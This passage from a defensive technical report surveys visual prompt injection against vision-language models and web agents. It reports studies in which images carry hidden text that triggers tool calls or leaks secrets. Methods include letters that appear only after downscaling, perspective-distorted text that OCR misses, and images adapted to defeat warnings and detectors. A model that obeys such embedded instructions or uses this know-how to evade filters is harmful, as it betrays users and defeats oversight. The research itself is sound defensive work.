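All of these defences assume that the attacker changes a sparse set of pixels. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, studied pictures that break this assumption. In scenes with busy textures, such as dense foliage or woven fabric, broad areas of light and dark form letters. The texture disguises the letters at full size, but shrinking the picture removes the texture and leaves the letters. Hybrid images, which show one thing close up and another from across the room, work on a similar principle.

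The researchers made 300 test pictures by pairing each of 30 instructions with ten scenes. They gave each picture to four models at 512 by 512 pixels and again at 64 by 64, and asked for a detailed description that included any visible text. Gemini 3 Pro then compared each description with the hidden instruction, without access to the picture. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the instruction appeared in the description of the small version but not in the description of the large one. The attack success rate therefore measures whether a model could read the text. This part of the study did not test whether the model would follow the instruction, and the study did not test whether people could spot the letters.

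At 64 pixels, the attack succeeded in 58.75% of cases on average, with rates of 60.33% for GPT-4o, 57.67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 62.67% for Qwen3.5-Plus and 54.33% for Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer generations. The researchers used only Qwen2.5-VL to select their training pictures, so the attack carried over to models from other companies. An existing image generator without their improvements reached 41.08%, which suggests that a less skilled attacker could still succeed in some cases.

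Success fell quickly when the small copy was larger:

| Size of the small copy | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 pixels | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 pixels | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 pixels | 5.60% |

The models differed most at 128 pixels, where the rate was 30.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 7.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. At 224 and 336 pixels, no model's rate exceeded 10.7%. Some of the successes at these two sizes may be due to chance, since a model can mention a faint word in one description and leave it out of the next.

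Zhao and colleagues call the reduction to 64 pixels a stress test and do not suggest that commercial models shrink images that far. The finding applies most directly to products that work from thumbnails. Whether it applies more widely is uncertain, because every test picture started at 512 pixels, so the results can't separate the effect of the final size from that of the reduction ratio. The study did not test shrinking a picture from 4,096 pixels to 512, which is the same eightfold reduction but leaves room for much more text.

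#### Noticing the text and acting on it

The researchers also placed the pictures on web pages and had two agents use them. The pages contained both harmless controls and controls that an attacker might want the agent to use. Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases, compared with 37.33% for baseline images, and took a relevant harmful action in 4.00%, compared with 2.33%. GPT-4o reported the instruction in 30.33% of cases, compared with 12.67% at baseline, and took a relevant harmful action in 3.67%, compared with 1.67%.

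With 300 pictures, 4.00% is 12 cases and 2.33% is seven, a difference too small to support a precise estimate of how much the pictures changed the agents' behaviour. The gap between reading and acting is much clearer, so the 58.75% figure should not be taken as a rate of hijacked agents. Whether an agent acts also depends on its tools, its instructions and what the page allows.

#### Why the usual filters fail

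The researchers tested the defences on a separate set of 100 pictures, with a smaller model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) and a different judge, so the rates below are not comparable with those above. The attack succeeded in 68% of cases without any defence, and in 67% with area averaging, a small median filter or light blurring. Hiding random parts of the picture left the rate at 68%, and JPEG compression followed by area averaging gave 69%.

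In the classic attack, the hidden content sits in isolated pixels, so averaging each one with its unaltered neighbours dilutes it. In these pictures, the neighbours belong to the same letter, so averaging leaves the letter visible. A stroke that is one pixel wide at 64 pixels is about eight pixels wide at 512, and the average of a dark area is still dark. Averaging does remove the fine texture that disguised the letter. A median filter also leaves the letter visible, since most of the values around a pixel in the middle of a stroke are similar to its own.

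The study's median filter covered only 3 by 3 pixels, and the larger windows from 2020 might do somewhat better. But a filter strong enough to erase a stroke of that width would also erase a receipt's own print of the same size. The coverage bound can't be used to detect these pictures either, because it measures how few pixels an attacker needs to change, and the hidden message here covers most of the image.

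#### Comparing the text at several sizes

A defence can instead check whether resizing changes the text in a picture. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, ScaleGuard, that reads the text in the 512-pixel picture and in nine smaller copies, made with three resizing methods at each of three sizes (256, 128 and 64 pixels). ScaleGuard rejects the picture if words absent from the large version appear consistently in the small ones.

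The researchers set ScaleGuard's thresholds using 30 attack pictures and 30 harmless ones, then tested it on 70 of each with different scenes. The attack pictures in both sets used the same ten hidden instructions, so the test does not show how well the thresholds work on new wording. ScaleGuard reduced the number of successful attacks from 43 of 70 (61.4%) to 17 (24.3%) and rejected none of the harmless pictures. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the 24.3% success rate is wide, from 14.3% to 34.3%.

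They then gave the attacker access to the finished detector and allowed one round of adaptation, fewer than a persistent attacker would get. On 40 new pictures, ScaleGuard cut the attack's success rate from 42.5% (17 pictures) to 15.0% (six). The detector rejected only 27.5% of these pictures, down from 40.0% before the adaptation. The final success rate was still lower than before, but the revised pictures were also less effective without any defence, which suggests that evading ScaleGuard made the text harder for the model to read.

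A stricter judge counted fewer successes overall, but the success rate still fell, from 15.7% to 5.7% for the original attack and from 17.5% to 7.5% after adaptation. The second comparison is based on only seven successful attacks, too few to rule out chance.

ScaleGuard raised no false alarms on 70 harmless pictures, but its true false positive rate could still be around 4%. Those pictures were also generated scenes, whereas receipts and contracts are full of small print that a model may misread when the image is shrunk. If several small copies produced the same misreading, ScaleGuard could mistake it for hidden text. Every upload requires ten readings, and the study reports no timings. A product that handles a few dozen invoices a day could probably manage the extra processing more easily than a chat service with millions of users.

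### What model providers document about resizing

To calculate the scaling ratio, a developer needs to know what size of image the model receives. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* is the most exact of the current guides because it includes code for computing that size. Claude limits both the length of an image's longer side and the number of 28-by-28-pixel patches. The limits are 2,576 pixels and 4,784 patches for Claude 4.7 and later models, and 1,568 pixels and 1,568 patches for older ones. The patch limit usually applies first. For example, a scanned page of 1,075 by 1,520 pixels is within the older models' length limit but has too many patches, so those models receive it at 924 by 1,307.

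OpenAI divides images into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and lets the developer choose a level of detail. At "original", GPT-6 Astra receives the image at full size unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels, and the service rejects any image of more than 30,000 patches. At "high", the service shrinks the image to at most 2,500 patches, and at "low", it shrinks the image to fit within 512 by 512 pixels. According to OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, GPT-5.6 rejects an image of 6,000 by 6,000 pixels at "original" but accepts a shrunken copy at "high".

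Applied to the 4,000-pixel square from earlier, the published rules give these sizes:

| Model and setting | Size the model receives | Share of pixels used if the method were nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1,932 × 1,932 | 23% |
| Older Claude models | 1,092 × 1,092 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" (the default) | 4,000 × 4,000 | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 1,600 × 1,600 | 16% |
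| GPT-6 Astra, "low" | 512 × 512 | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.5, "original" (the default) | 3,200 × 3,200 | 64% |
| Gemini 4 | Not stated | Unknown |

The last column shows the worst case. The services may well use safe resizing methods, but none of the providers' guides names the method, so a developer can't tell whether the true share is 7% or 100%.

Google's *Media resolution* gives less information than the other guides. For Gemini 3 and 4, it lists only the approximate number of tokens per image, from 280 at the lowest setting to 2,240 at the highest, with 1,120 as the default. It doesn't give pixel dimensions, so developers can't calculate the ratio.

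PDFs pose another problem because Anthropic converts their pages to images at sizes the developer does not control. A product can avoid this by rendering the pages itself and sending them as images.

Documented rules can change too. An earlier version of OpenAI's guide *Images and vision* limited GPT-5.2 to 1,536 patches at high detail, while the current version allows 6,144. Switching models can also change the size of the resized image, even if the product's code stays the same. GPT-5.4 defaults to "high" detail and GPT-5.5 to "original", so the same request produces a 1,600-pixel copy of the square with GPT-5.4 and a 3,200-pixel copy with GPT-5.5.

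A separate screening service may also process a different version of the image from the one the model receives. Google Cloud's *Supported image formats and dimensions* states that its text-detection service uses the original image up to 75 million pixels. The 4,000-pixel square has 16 million, so the service would process it at full size even if the model received a copy 1,092 pixels wide.

### One copy for the user, the screening tool and the model

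The surest way to prevent text from emerging during downscaling is to reject oversized images, as Trail of Bits recommends. Anthropic's service shrinks large images by default, but if the developer sets the "oversized_image" option to "error", it rejects them and reports the largest size that fits. The option applies to each image separately and does not work for PDF documents. Even without this option, the service rejects oversized screenshots that an agent returns through Anthropic's computer-use and browser tools.

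A strict cap suits screenshots and scans better than phone photos, which often exceed the limits of older models. A model that accepts large images avoids this problem but costs more to use. On GPT-6 Astra, the 4,000-pixel square takes up 15,625 patches, which OpenAI bills as 18,750 tokens. At "high" detail, the same image is billed as 3,000 tokens.

Products that have to shrink images can do it once, on their own servers, before any other component uses the picture. Area averaging is a good choice. The product then sends the same resized file to the screening tool, the user and the model, with the provider's own resizing switched off where possible. This prevents the model from working from a different picture than the one the tool or user approved. Anthropic also recommends resizing before upload, but its reason is to make the positions Claude reports match the developer's copy of the picture.

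A preview works only if it displays that file. Many interfaces make a separate thumbnail from the original, which may not show the hidden text if it is made with another method or at another size. Browsers also resize pictures to fit the page, so the user should be able to open the copy at its actual size. For pictures like those in the November study, a small view may show the text more clearly than an enlarged one, because coarse letters tend to be easier to read from a distance.

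Trail of Bits advises against relying on the least vulnerable resizing method for protection, partly because attacks are not limited to the common methods. The November results support that advice, since area averaging left 67% of the broad-letter attacks working, although it remains the best-supported choice against sparse changes. A product that uses it still needs a preview or a check on the small copy. It should also keep that copy for a while, because investigators may not be able to tell from the original upload what the model received.

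## Filters, text extraction and warnings around an unchanged model

Careful resizing gives the user, the screening tool and the model the same picture, but small print that was legible in the upload usually stays legible in the resized copy. Most developers use a model through another company's API and can't change how it responds to that small print. They can alter the picture before the model receives it, run a separate check on it, or add a warning to the request. These measures are quick to install, but each fails to stop some hidden instructions.

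| Control | How it works | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compression or blurring | Removes fine detail from every picture | Text that is still readable afterwards |
| OCR and a text check | Extracts words and looks for instructions among them | Distorted text, pixel patterns, pictures without words |
| Image detector | Looks for traces of tampering, or has another model judge the picture | Attacks unlike those its designers had in mind |
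| Warning to the model | Tells the model to treat text in images as data | Any instruction that the model follows despite the warning |

### Seven defences on the same images

*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of these defences on three commercial models in September 2026. The researchers took 100 document images from DocVQA, a public test collection, each with an ordinary question about its contents. The model also had a tool that the question didn't require, with standing instructions to use it only if the user's request explicitly called for it. The researchers then added readable text to each image to trigger one particular tool call.

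An attack succeeded only if the model made that exact call, with the right tool name and arguments, in the format that software executes. A response that only announced the call or wrote it as program code did not count. This strict definition suits a study of harm, because a call with a misspelled name would fail in a real product. It also means that a low success rate doesn't prove the image had no effect on the model.

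| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Warning to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Warning to use tools only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution, then enlarging | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| OCR text with suspected instructions removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same OCR text plus a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
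| Full OCR text marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

No defence brought the rate of unwanted calls near zero for all three models. Marking the full OCR text as untrusted gave the lowest average rate, but GPT-5.5 still made the unwanted call for about one image in five. Halving the resolution worked best for GPT-5.5 but poorly for Gemini, so a developer who switches models has to test the defences again. Each percentage is based on 100 images, so small gaps such as 3% against 6% could easily be chance.

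Real protection may be weaker than these figures suggest, because Chen and colleagues made the images for undefended models and did not adapt them to any of the defences. They also stopped searching for each image at the first success, so some images might have failed on a second attempt even without a defence. That would make every defence look slightly better than it is.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, every image was part of the user's message. They expect fewer attacks to succeed when the image arrives in a tool result, because developers train models to give those results less weight, but they did not test this.

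### Compression and blurring

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones less precisely. Shrinking and re-enlarging a picture also removes fine detail. Both methods can disrupt optimised pixel patterns, which depend on small, exact differences between pixels.

Yang, Yang and colleagues tested this in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack* in May 2026. They altered pictures slightly so that a model would carry out a different task from the one the user had typed. They computed the changes on MiniGPT-4, an older open model, then tried the pictures on it and four others of a similar age. Without a defence, the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time on every model for everyday photographs from the MSCOCO collection. They then applied five defences to pictures from three collections.

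| Defence | Lowest success rate on any model and collection | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 6% | 25% |
| Random resizing and padding | 5% | 39% |
| Slight random rotation | 10% | 35% |
| SmoothVLM, which combines answers for randomly masked copies | 0% | 10% |
| DPS, which uses partial views and a corrective prompt | 0% | 72% |

SmoothVLM did best, but it has to run the model on several copies of every picture. Masking may also cover the one figure that matters on a receipt.

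Compression was much less effective against the readable text in Chen and colleagues' images, leaving Gemini 3.1 Pro at 65%. Light blurring and JPEG compression also barely affected the broad letters that Zhao and colleagues hid in textured scenes.

Pixel patterns may also be the lesser threat to commercial models. Chen and colleagues tested three existing methods that compute such patterns on other models. None got GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 to make the exact tool call, and the best succeeded 10% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Compression is therefore more useful for products built on open models, where an attacker can download the same model and compute the pattern directly on it.

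The effect of a transformation also depends on how well the model reads altered text. In Cisco's tests, rotating an image by 30 degrees roughly halved the attack success rate for Claude, Mistral and Qwen3-VL, but only reduced it from 7.7% to 6.1% for GPT-4o.

A more selective filter blurs only the suspicious parts of an image. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) describes one for smart glasses and similar devices, whose cameras may pick up a sign that someone has planted. OCR finds regions of text, a language model scores how risky each one is, and the filter blurs those that score above a threshold. The filter often cut attack success by more than 80% and left the rest of the scene sharp. If the threshold is low, it can blur text that the user needs. It also can't blur text that OCR misses.

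### Extracting the text and checking it

An OCR screen first extracts the words from the copy of the image that the model will receive. A classifier or language model then checks whether any of them look like instructions to an AI system. If they do, the product can reject the file, delete the passage from the extracted text or pass everything on with a warning.

#### Text that OCR does not recover

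In July 2026 the security vendor DeepKeep announced a set of attacks it called InkJect. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) reports that DeepKeep found that distorting the perspective of text in an image was enough to defeat OCR-based scanning, while the models could still read the text. The company named GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as susceptible, and said it had informed OpenAI and Anthropic.

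The image in DeepKeep's administrator-account demonstration was in a public code repository that a developer had asked the model to work from. The developer never uploaded the image, so a filter applied only to uploads would not have checked it.

DeepKeep sells protection against such attacks, and Davison reports only that success rates varied between models. The finding therefore shows that OCR and a model can read the same picture differently, but not how often they do. Such differences are plausible because OCR programs work best on clean, level text, while vision-language models learn from photographs of all kinds.

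Some concealed text is easier to recover, such as pale text on a white background. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) runs OCR twice on screenshots of web pages, once on the original and once on a copy in which software has inverted the nearly white areas to make pale text stand out. In one example, the original looked like an ordinary government form, but the second reading revealed instructions to override the user's task. Without the inverted copy, the share of attacks that SnapGuard detected fell from 66% to 57%.

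No such adjustment helps with NVIDIA's picture puzzles, which contain no words.

#### Instructions that do not look like instructions

The text check can also fail when OCR has worked perfectly. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested PromptArmor, which asks GPT-4o whether a passage contains a malicious instruction. PromptArmor caught 96% of the explicit instructions in one set of web page text, but only 1% of the instructions in pop-up windows, where other text obscured them. Detection fell from 70% to 36% when the researchers rewrote a set of forum posts by hand to remove the explicit commands but keep the attacker's purpose. They did not use software to search for wording that evades the check.

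Errors in text extraction add to errors in detection. PromptArmor caught 92% of the explicit instructions from an attack that hides faint elements in web pages when the instructions were supplied as plain text. When Du and colleagues used DeepSeek-OCR to extract text from screenshots of the same attack, PromptArmor caught 39%. The samples were not identical, but OCR can lose faint words and mixes the instruction with all the other text on the page. On average across eight attacks, PromptArmor caught 29% after OCR, and the other four text detectors caught 7% or less.

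OCR can also take longer than a user will wait. DeepSeek-OCR averaged 79 seconds per screenshot in these tests. With Tesseract, an older and simpler program, SnapGuard finished its whole check in 1.8 seconds.

#### What the model should receive afterwards

In Chen and colleagues' OCR tests, the model received the original image alongside the extracted text, so an instruction deleted from the text could still take effect through the image. This probably explains why filtering the text left attack success rates of 38%, 19% and 46%. A product that needs only the words could withhold the image and send just the checked text, but it would lose the layout that shows, for example, which number on a receipt is the total.

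Extracting text from an image may make an instruction in it more effective. In Cisco's tests on GPT-4o, readable instructions in images succeeded 7.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% for the same kind of attack in typed text. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) finds that models can transcribe a command from a page image and still not carry it out. DeepKeep, however, reports models that refused an instruction as text but followed it in an image. This need not contradict the lower average rate for images, because DeepKeep's results are selected cases on newer models.

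A product that copies words out of a picture should mark them as untrusted before they reach the model. In the September study, the researchers placed a short notice before and after the full OCR text, telling the model not to follow instructions inside it. This worked better on average than removing suspected instructions and adding a warning. The study did not test full OCR text without the notices, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from the notices and how much from having a second copy of the words.

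### Detectors that examine the picture

An image detector examines the picture itself and need not extract any text. Some detectors use another vision-language model to check whether the picture looks malicious, while others measure statistical properties of the pixels. ScaleGuard, a specialised detector, compares the text in an image at different sizes to find instructions that appear when the image shrinks.

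Liu and colleagues compared 12 text and image detectors on attacks against web agents. Their image collection had 2,022 malicious pictures and 948 harmless ones. The best single image detector was a prompt that asked GPT-4o for a verdict. It caught 75% to 94% of the screenshots in four sets of attacks that visibly changed the page, but only 0% to 3% when the attacks used slight pixel changes. It wrongly flagged only two of the harmless pictures.

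Combining detectors had limited benefit. Flagging an image when any image detector flagged it raised average detection from 38% to 50%, but it also raised the false positive rate from 0.2% to 14%. Requiring a majority of detectors to flag the image eliminated false positives but reduced detection to 1%, because most of the detectors missed most of the attacks.

Classifiers trained on known attacks did not reliably detect new ones. A simple text classifier trained on one set of malicious forum posts caught 90% of similar posts but none of the other attacks. Image classifiers sometimes detected new attacks, but they also raised more false alarms.

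#### SnapGuard's two signals

Du and colleagues designed SnapGuard to run quickly on an ordinary processor. Besides checking the extracted text for phrases that ask for clicks, passwords or a change of task, it measures how much the picture's local contrast varies:

φ = mean(g²) − (mean(g))²

Here g is how sharply brightness changes at each pixel. An ordinary web page mixes photographs, text and empty space, so it has a high φ. Du and colleagues observed that malicious screenshots tend to be smoother, and SnapGuard flags pictures whose φ falls below a threshold. Two harmless examples scored about 17,000, and two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672.

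SnapGuard detected 66% of attacks on average, with a false positive rate of 9%. Its detection rate ranged from 82% on one set of visible attacks to 13% on screenshots that contained subtly altered product photographs. In the same tests, GPT-4o with a detection prompt caught 55% of attacks with no false positives, but took 14.5 seconds per image. SnapGuard's smoothness signal suits busy web pages. A scanned receipt is mostly blank paper, so the threshold might flag a large share of harmless receipts unless the developer recalibrates it on real ones.

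A detector's results can differ widely between studies. JailGuard, which compares the answers a model gives to several altered copies of a picture, wrongly flagged 3% of harmless embedded images in Liu and colleagues' tests and 54% in Du and colleagues' tests, although Du and colleagues followed Liu and colleagues' benchmark. Developers therefore need to measure false alarms on their own files.

#### DE-FIVE and the missing false positive rate

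Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *DE-FIVE*, built a detector for optimised pixel patterns that requires no training. It first uses a Fourier transform to separate the picture's coarse structure from its fine detail, and measures how the energy is spread between them. It then runs the vision encoder on the picture and on 50 copies with 99% of the content randomly hidden. The encoder's vectors shift when most of the picture disappears, and DE-FIVE compares that shift with the average for 32 known malicious images. The final score is a weighted sum:

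score = α × frequency score + (1 − α) × similarity to known attacks

Zhong and colleagues set α to 0.2 for prompt injection, which gives most of the weight to the encoder. On the open model LLaVA-1.6, DE-FIVE reached an AUROC of 95.4%. AUROC is the probability that a random malicious image scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. VLMGuard, the best earlier method in the comparison, reached 92.9%, and JailGuard reached 66.6%.

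These are strong scores, but developers need to choose a threshold for a product, and an AUROC doesn't measure the false positive rate at that threshold. The test set had 300 malicious images and only 25 harmless ones. A single false positive would have made the rate 4%, so the test could not have established a rate of 1%. Zhong and colleagues also chose α by comparing results across settings, which may have raised the scores a little.

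The malicious images in this test changed the language, tone or political slant of an answer, and were not designed to trigger tool calls. They relied on computed pixel changes, so the test gives no evidence about plain printed instructions. A developer who uses a commercial model has no access to its encoder and would have to run an open one alongside it. The frequency score works without an encoder, but reached only 86.5% by itself.

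### Telling the model to treat image text as data

The easiest defence to add is a few sentences in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. There the developer can tell the model that any text inside an image is material to read or summarise, and that only the user can authorise an action. Unlike an OCR filter, this warning covers any text the model can read, including faint or distorted text. But nothing guarantees that the model will follow the warning over instructions in the image. Changing how the model weighs such rules requires retraining it or adjusting its internal activity.

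In the September study, a warning to treat image text as data reduced the attack's success rate from 47% to 11% on Claude Opus 4.7 and from 85% to 14% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 47% to 36% on GPT-5.5. A more specific warning, which prohibited tool calls the user had not requested and described the kind of text the attack used, left the rate on GPT-5.5 at 46%.

A warning also did little to protect secrets. In another test, Chen and colleagues put invented personal details in the system prompt and told the model not to reveal them. Images still led Claude Opus 4.7 to disclose the targeted detail in 90% of cases, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 99%. A receipt assistant's prompt should therefore not contain an employee's bank details while it reads a stranger's invoice.

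The same study includes one test of warnings against an adaptive attack. The researchers simulated OpenClaw, an open-source agent, connected to a public Discord channel. Its system prompt forbade the model to follow instructions in outside material, and software wrapped each outsider's message in further warnings. Text-only attacks failed every time against GPT-5.5 and succeeded 32% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers combined a message with an image and revised the image against the defended agent, the success rate rose to 90% against GPT-5.5 and 100% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The image was not solely responsible for the increase, since the message also helped to get around the wrapping.

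The user's own wording can weaken a warning too. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* reports that models carry out more commands from page images when the user permits it. An employee who types "do whatever this form requires" gives that permission without knowing what the form contains. A product can reduce this risk by offering specific requests, such as "file this receipt", instead of an open text box.

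### Why most alerts may be false

Detectors perform worse in use than you would expect from their test scores, because hostile files are rare. Suppose a product receives a million uploads and 100 of them are hostile. A detector that catches 90% of hostile files and has a false positive rate of 1% will correctly flag 90 files. It will also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless files, so only about 0.9% of its alerts will be real.

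In general, if p is the share of uploads that are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of alerts that are real = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

When p is very small, the false positive rate affects the result far more than the detection rate. Raising detection from 90% to 100% in this example would add ten correct alerts and leave all 9,999 false alerts.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
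|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 66% | 9% | 66 | 89,991 | 0.07% |

The last row uses SnapGuard's average results. None of the published tests described above could confirm the 0.01% rate in the third row. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 948 harmless pictures, its actual false positive rate could be about 0.3%, or 3,000 false alerts in a million uploads. Confirming a 0.01% rate would take about 30,000 harmless files with no false alarms.

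The calculation also assumes one check per upload. Liu and colleagues point out that a web page contains many pieces, any of which can trigger an alert. Their combined text detector wrongly flagged 2.5% of individual comments. With 6.7 comments on an average page, and assuming independent errors, it would wrongly flag about

1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.717 = 15.5%

of pages. A forty-page contract checked page by page has the same problem.

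Hostile files are more common in some products than in others. If one upload in 100 were hostile, as might happen on a public form that attackers had discovered, about 48% of alerts from the first detector in the table would be correct. Developers should estimate what share of uploads will be hostile before they decide what an alert will do.

#### Blocking, restricting tools or asking the user

Automatic blocking would turn away 9,999 honest uploads to stop 90 hostile ones. That might be acceptable for a service that can easily ask for another copy, but most expenses departments would soon switch it off. The ten hostile files that raised no alert would still get through, and an attacker who sees a rejection can revise the file and try again. Blocking makes more sense for narrow checks that rarely flag honest files, such as whether a file decodes as its declared format.

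Restricting tools makes a false alarm much less disruptive. After an alert, the receipt assistant could still read the merchant, date and total and prepare a draft claim, but it could not send email or search other people's records until a member of staff had looked at the file. An honest employee might notice only a short delay. The assistant should not regain full access just because a file raised no alert, since the detector misses one hostile file in ten even in this favourable example.

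Asking the user whether to proceed is the weakest response when 99 alerts in 100 are false, because people soon learn to dismiss them. It also gives no protection if the user is the attacker. If a product asks anyway, it should show the suspicious passage and the exact action the model proposed, such as an email to an address outside the company. An employee can judge these details more easily than a general warning that an image may be unsafe.

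A product can also send flagged files to a slower check before a person reviews them. GPT-4o took 14.5 seconds per picture in Du and colleagues' tests. At that speed, checking all one million uploads would take about 168 days of processing, while checking only the 10,089 flagged files would take about 41 hours. If the slower check also caught 90% of hostile files and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, independently of the first detector, it would leave 81 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. Real detectors are unlikely to be independent, so the slower check would probably miss some of those 81 hostile files, but a small team could review the remaining files by hand.

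## Training and steering models to ignore instructions in media

Whoever controls a model can train it to give instructions in media less weight, or can steer it by shifting its internal calculations while it answers, whereas filters and warnings leave the model unchanged. In tests on small open models, both training and steering have nearly stopped the models from following instructions in images. However, those tests used simple attacks that the researchers did not adapt to the defences.

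### How models learn which instructions come first

Software labels every message to a model with a role. In OpenAI's scheme, system messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from the company that built the product, user messages from the person using it, and tool messages from programs the model has called. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed that models learn to rank these roles by priority, a ranking known as an instruction hierarchy. OpenAI ranks them in the order listed above, from highest priority to lowest.

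Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking through the responses that each role allows. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting from the top. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

The model therefore obeys a lower-priority instruction unless doing so would break a higher-priority one. Suppose the developer of the receipt assistant has forbidden it to send expense records outside the company, and a tool result contains an instruction to email them to a stranger. The model can't obey both, so it should ignore the instruction in the tool result. But an instruction to add a second item to the claim may not conflict with any higher-priority instruction, in which case the formula would let the model obey it. Howard's hidden algebra problem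 got through in much the same way, because it fitted the user's request.

A ranking also helps only if the model can tell which text is an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that the same email can be data in one conversation and an instruction in another, depending on the messages around it.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's high-scoring answers more likely, to train GPT-5-Mini to follow the ranking. Each task had a simple rule from a higher role, such as never revealing a PIN, and a short program that checked whether the answer followed it. A second model acted as the attacker. It wrote a lower-ranked message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, tested it on the current version and revised it. The researchers also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that GPT-5-Mini could not earn a high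 score by refusing everything.

Training raised the share of responses that followed the higher-ranked rule from 84.1% to 94.1% on average across 16 tests. When human testers adapted their attacks to the model, the share rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the testers still succeeded about one time in eight. Ordinary conversation got slightly worse, with evaluators preferring the trained model's answers to those of OpenAI's older o1 model 66% of the time, down from 71%. The training tasks consisted of text, so these figures don't measure resistance to instructions in images.

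### Where an uploaded image falls in the ranking

An uploaded picture is normally part of the user's message. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), existing methods rank instructions by the type of message they arrive in and treat all instructions in one message type as equals. A model that applied such a ranking literally would give an instruction printed on an uploaded hotel invoice the same authority as the user's typed request, but less if a tool had fetched the invoice.

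Model providers do not intend their models to obey instructions in media. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, images, quoted text and tool outputs have no authority, even inside a user's message. The model should ignore instructions in them, even those that conflict with no other instructions, unless someone with authority has told it to follow them. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude should similarly treat instructions in documents, search results and other shared content as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them but act on what the user wants.

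These documents describe goals, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not fully meet them yet. OpenAI revised its document in August 2026, but the main changes concern other matters, such as conversations with teenagers, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

#### What tests show about an image's authority

In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing which instruction a model follows when an image conflicts with the user's own words. They gave six models pairs of incompatible instructions, one as text and one as a picture of text, such as to write a sentence about a cat and to write one about a dog. Each model received 420 such requests, which varied in the order of the instructions and in which one was typed. All six models followed the typed instruction more often than the pictured one, by a ratio ranging from about 2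 to 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 300 to 1 for Kimi-K2.6.

The models therefore did not automatically give text in an image the same authority as typed text. But when the image contained the only instruction, they followed it nearly every time. A model may readily follow an instruction on a receipt if the employee has typed nothing that contradicts it.

Chen and colleagues expect an image to have more influence in a user's message than in a tool result, but they did not test this, and it remains conjecture. A direct test would send the same picture by both routes and keep everything else the same. Zhang and colleagues placed images in both kinds of message, but with different tasks and different definitions of a successful attack, so their results can't show which placement has more influence.

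#### Training a model to rank images with the user

Some researchers deliberately give instructions in images the same authority as the user's. In *Seeing Through Conflicts*, Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026) wanted to stop hostile users from evading a system prompt by putting a forbidden request in a picture. They took 7,192 pairs of a system rule and a user request, half of which conflicted, and turned requests into pictures of text. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for following the system rule when the two conflicted and the user's request when they did not. The table shows how often attacks got fully harmful answers from Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model.

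| Training | Harmful request written in the image | Harmful request split between image and text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 29.0% |
| None, with safety rules in the system prompt | 13.8% | 27.0% |
| Text requests, with the same rules | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| Image requests, with the same rules | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Half text, half image, with the same rules | 0.0% | 5.4% |

Training on text alone carried over only partly to images. Compared with no training, training on text requests made the 4B model more vulnerable to a third attack, which used mirrored text, while mixed training made it slightly less vulnerable.

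These results apply to hostile users. The same training could backfire when an innocent employee uploads a stranger's invoice, because half of the examples reward the model for following instructions in a picture. Sansoterra and colleagues did not test typed requests that conflict with an image. When Zhang and colleagues trained three open models on harmless instructions presented as pictures, with no attacks in the data, the success rate of injections in images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. A product that accepts files from third parties needs a model that distinguishes the user's own instructions from those in attached files.

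### Steering the model back to the user's request

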